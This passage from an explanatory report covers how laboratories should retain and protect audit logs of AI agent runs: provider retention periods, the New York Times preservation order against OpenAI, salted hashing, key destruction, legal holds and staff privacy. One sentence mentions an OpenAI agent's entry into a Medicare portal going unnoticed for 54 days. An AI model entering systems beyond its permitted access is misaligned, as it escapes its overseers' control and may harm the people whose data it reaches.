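| US policy on synthetic DNA | Suppliers' screening records | At least eight years |
| US federal grants | Records relevant to the award | Three years from the final financial report |
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API, most models | Prompts and responses | Not retained by default; up to two years if flagged |
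| Anthropic, Fable and Mythos 5 to 5.2 | Prompts and responses | At least 30 days |
| Google, Gemini API | Prompts, context and output | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models | Flagged prompts | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Mythos, GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |

### Why the provider's copy is not an archive

Every provider's default retention period is shorter than six months, and problems often take more than a month to find. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice its agent's entry into the Medicare portal. If it had kept the logs of that run for only 30 days, the evidence would have been deleted before anyone looked for it.

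A provider's copy is also incomplete. It may include the model's request for 5 µL in well A7, but the approval, the check by the device service and the instrument's data file never pass through the provider's computers. OpenAI warns that when an agent uses another company's tool server, that company's retention policy applies to whatever the agent sends there.

The customer may have no right to read the monitoring logs, which exist for the provider's own checks. Google offers a separate log that customers can read, but Google's *Data logging and sharing* says that its entries expire after 55 days at most, unless the project's owner saves them to a dataset. A laboratory should therefore write its own log during the run. If it suspects that someone has altered that log, it can compare it with the provider's copy until the provider's entries expire.

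### The New York Times preservation order

A lawsuit can also make a provider keep data it had promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and in January 2025 they raised its deletion of ChatGPT's output logs with the court. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) ordered the company to preserve, until further notice, all output logs it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she refused.

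A second judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they might be infringing copyright.

The order affected people with no part in the dispute. OpenAI's list of those affected, quoted by the programmer Willison, included API customers without a zero-retention agreement. A chemistry group without such an agreement would have had its API prompts preserved because of a dispute over newspaper articles. Customers with zero retention were not affected because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

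OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). It also had to keep preserving the outputs of certain agreed accounts.

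Preserved records may eventually go to the opposing party in a lawsuit. In March 2026 the magistrate judge told OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A laboratory should assume that a court it has never dealt with can change a provider's deletion date.

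### Deleting the content and keeping the proof

Removing a record would break the hash chain, so the laboratory should keep the short event record and delete only the payload, such as the full prompt. The event record contains the payload's hash, so the chain still passes its checks.

Someone could still recover a short payload, such as an injection command, by hashing every likely value. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, before it computes the hash:

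```
c = H(s ‖ p)
```

Here p is the payload, s is the salt and c is the value in the event record. The laboratory stores the salt with the payload and deletes them together. With a 32-byte salt, nobody can test guesses about the payload against c after the deletion.

| Question for a verifier | Payload and salt kept | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed or removed the event record? | Can check | Can check |
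| Did the record exist when the laboratory anchored the log? | Can check | Can check |
| What did the prompt say? | Can read it | Cannot tell |
| Is a copy from someone's email genuine? | Can check | Cannot tell |

If the laboratory might later need to confirm a copy of the prompt, it could leave the salt with an outside party, such as a university archivist, who could help with the check without being able to read the prompt beforehand.

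Backups make deletion harder, because copies of a payload may be on tapes and disks that nobody remembers. The laboratory can encrypt each payload when it writes it and later destroy the key, which makes every copy unreadable at once. It has to keep the keys out of the ordinary backups, or copies of them may survive too. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, destroying one event's key doesn't make the event unreadable while the key to its batch survives. If the laboratory grouped payloads by deletion date, it could destroy each batch's key on that date.

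Each deletion should create its own record, with the time, the rule applied and the person or program responsible. This record is evidence that the laboratory ran the deletion, but no log can prove that nobody kept a copy.

### A retention schedule for the twelve samples

Suppose the twelve-sample run took place on 1 December 2026, the project ends on 30 June 2027 and the paper appears on 1 March 2028. A laboratory might use this invented schedule:

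| Record | Period | Deletion date | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, retrieved passages and model reasoning | Two years after the project ends | 30 June 2029 | Time, model version, salted hash |
| The same, if a published claim depends on them | Ten years after publication | 1 March 2038 | Time, model version, salted hash |
| Approvals: screen text, reasons and the name behind "C1" | Six years after the project ends | 30 June 2033 | Limits, times and the pseudonym |
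| Instrument commands and refusals | Ten years after publication | 1 March 2038 | Salted hashes |
| Raw instrument files | Ten years after publication | 1 March 2038 | Salted hashes |

Command logs have to be kept as long as the raw data, because a peak area is hard to interpret without the injection volume. Ten years is the German Research Foundation's usual retention period for research data. Keeping approvals for six years matches the usual US time limit on misconduct allegations in research funded by the Public Health Service. Questions about who authorised something are most likely to come up in misconduct cases.

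If a chemist signs one hash of a whole approval, nobody can check her signature after the laboratory deletes the screen text. The software can instead hash each part separately and have her sign the list of hashes, so that her signature can still be checked against the remaining parts.

The two-year retention period for ordinary prompts is the least certain choice. The laboratory could test it by checking how old records are when people open them. If 98 of 100 lookups are for records less than a year old, two years seems longer than necessary, though the other two lookups may have been the most important.

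A laboratory must pause scheduled deletion of the relevant records during a dispute. If a critic challenges the A7 result in May 2029, the laboratory should place a legal hold, an instruction to suspend deletion, on that project's records and their encryption keys. The hold should list the projects, people and dates it covers, who ordered it and when someone will review it. The person under suspicion should not decide its scope. If the dispute ends that September, the laboratory should delete the overdue prompts then, rather than restart the two-year retention period. A hold on one project is much less intrusive than the order against OpenAI, which at first covered every output log and was eventually narrowed to a list of accounts.

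### Who may read what

Most readers need only part of the log, and the person who runs the storage may not need to read any of it.

| Reader | Can open | Needs further permission for |
|---|---|---|
| Chemist | Her own prompts; commands, approvals and results from her projects | Colleagues' prompts |
| Group leader | Commands, approvals, refusals and results from the group's projects | Prompts and response times of named people |
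| Incident investigator | Event records from the affected period | Payloads and names, one stated event at a time |
| Outside reviewer | A redacted copy, with proofs that its records belong to the log | Anything behind a redaction |
| Storage administrator | File sizes, error messages and backups of encrypted data | Encryption keys |

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a similar arrangement on a much larger scale. By default, no employee can read the retained conversations. If the company's safety systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records every access. This is the company's own description, but a laboratory could copy the design.

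Each entry in an access log should include the reader, the records opened, the time and the reason. The log should also include searches and exports, since someone can learn a lot from search results without opening a record. It should be on a separate system, and someone with no other access to the audit trail should review it. The access log also holds data about staff, so it needs its own deletion date.

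Labs should redact a copy of the log and keep the original intact. The software can replace each removed passage with a label such as "patient detail" or "unpublished structure", so that readers know something was removed and roughly why. The exceptions are passwords and access tokens, which the software should remove before it writes the record.

### Does prompt logging become staff surveillance?

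The objection is serious because an intrusive manager could use the logs to see who starts late or asks the agent basic questions. Even if the laboratory installs the system with good intentions, the next group leader may not share them.

European law already limits such uses. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an engineer whose employer had monitored his messages on a work account and then dismissed him. The Romanian courts had not established whether the company had warned him in advance. Notice alone may not be enough, and consent is a weak basis because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. The AI Act also discourages such uses, because a laboratory that uses AI to evaluate its staff from the audit trail would be operating a high-risk system, even if the agent that produced the trail was exempt.

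Surveillance could also make the log less complete. A student who expects her supervisor to read her prompts may put her naive questions to a chatbot on her own phone. The laboratory would then have no record of where an idea came from, and perhaps some unpublished data would leak too.

Restricting access to prompt logs is a better compromise than not logging prompts at all. Having no prompt logs would protect staff best, but an investigator could then find out only what the agent did, not what anyone had asked it to do. The laboratory can state in writing that it will not use the audit trail for performance reviews, let staff see who has opened their records, and give a staff representative a say when someone asks to match a pseudonym to a name. It can also round approval times to the nearest hour in managers' copies to hide how quickly each person approves requests, while keeping the exact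 times for investigations.

The access log can be used to check whether these promises are kept. If managers opened individual prompts 50 times in a year and only 10 of those lookups had an incident number or a scientific question attached, the other 40 would be good evidence that the objectors were right.
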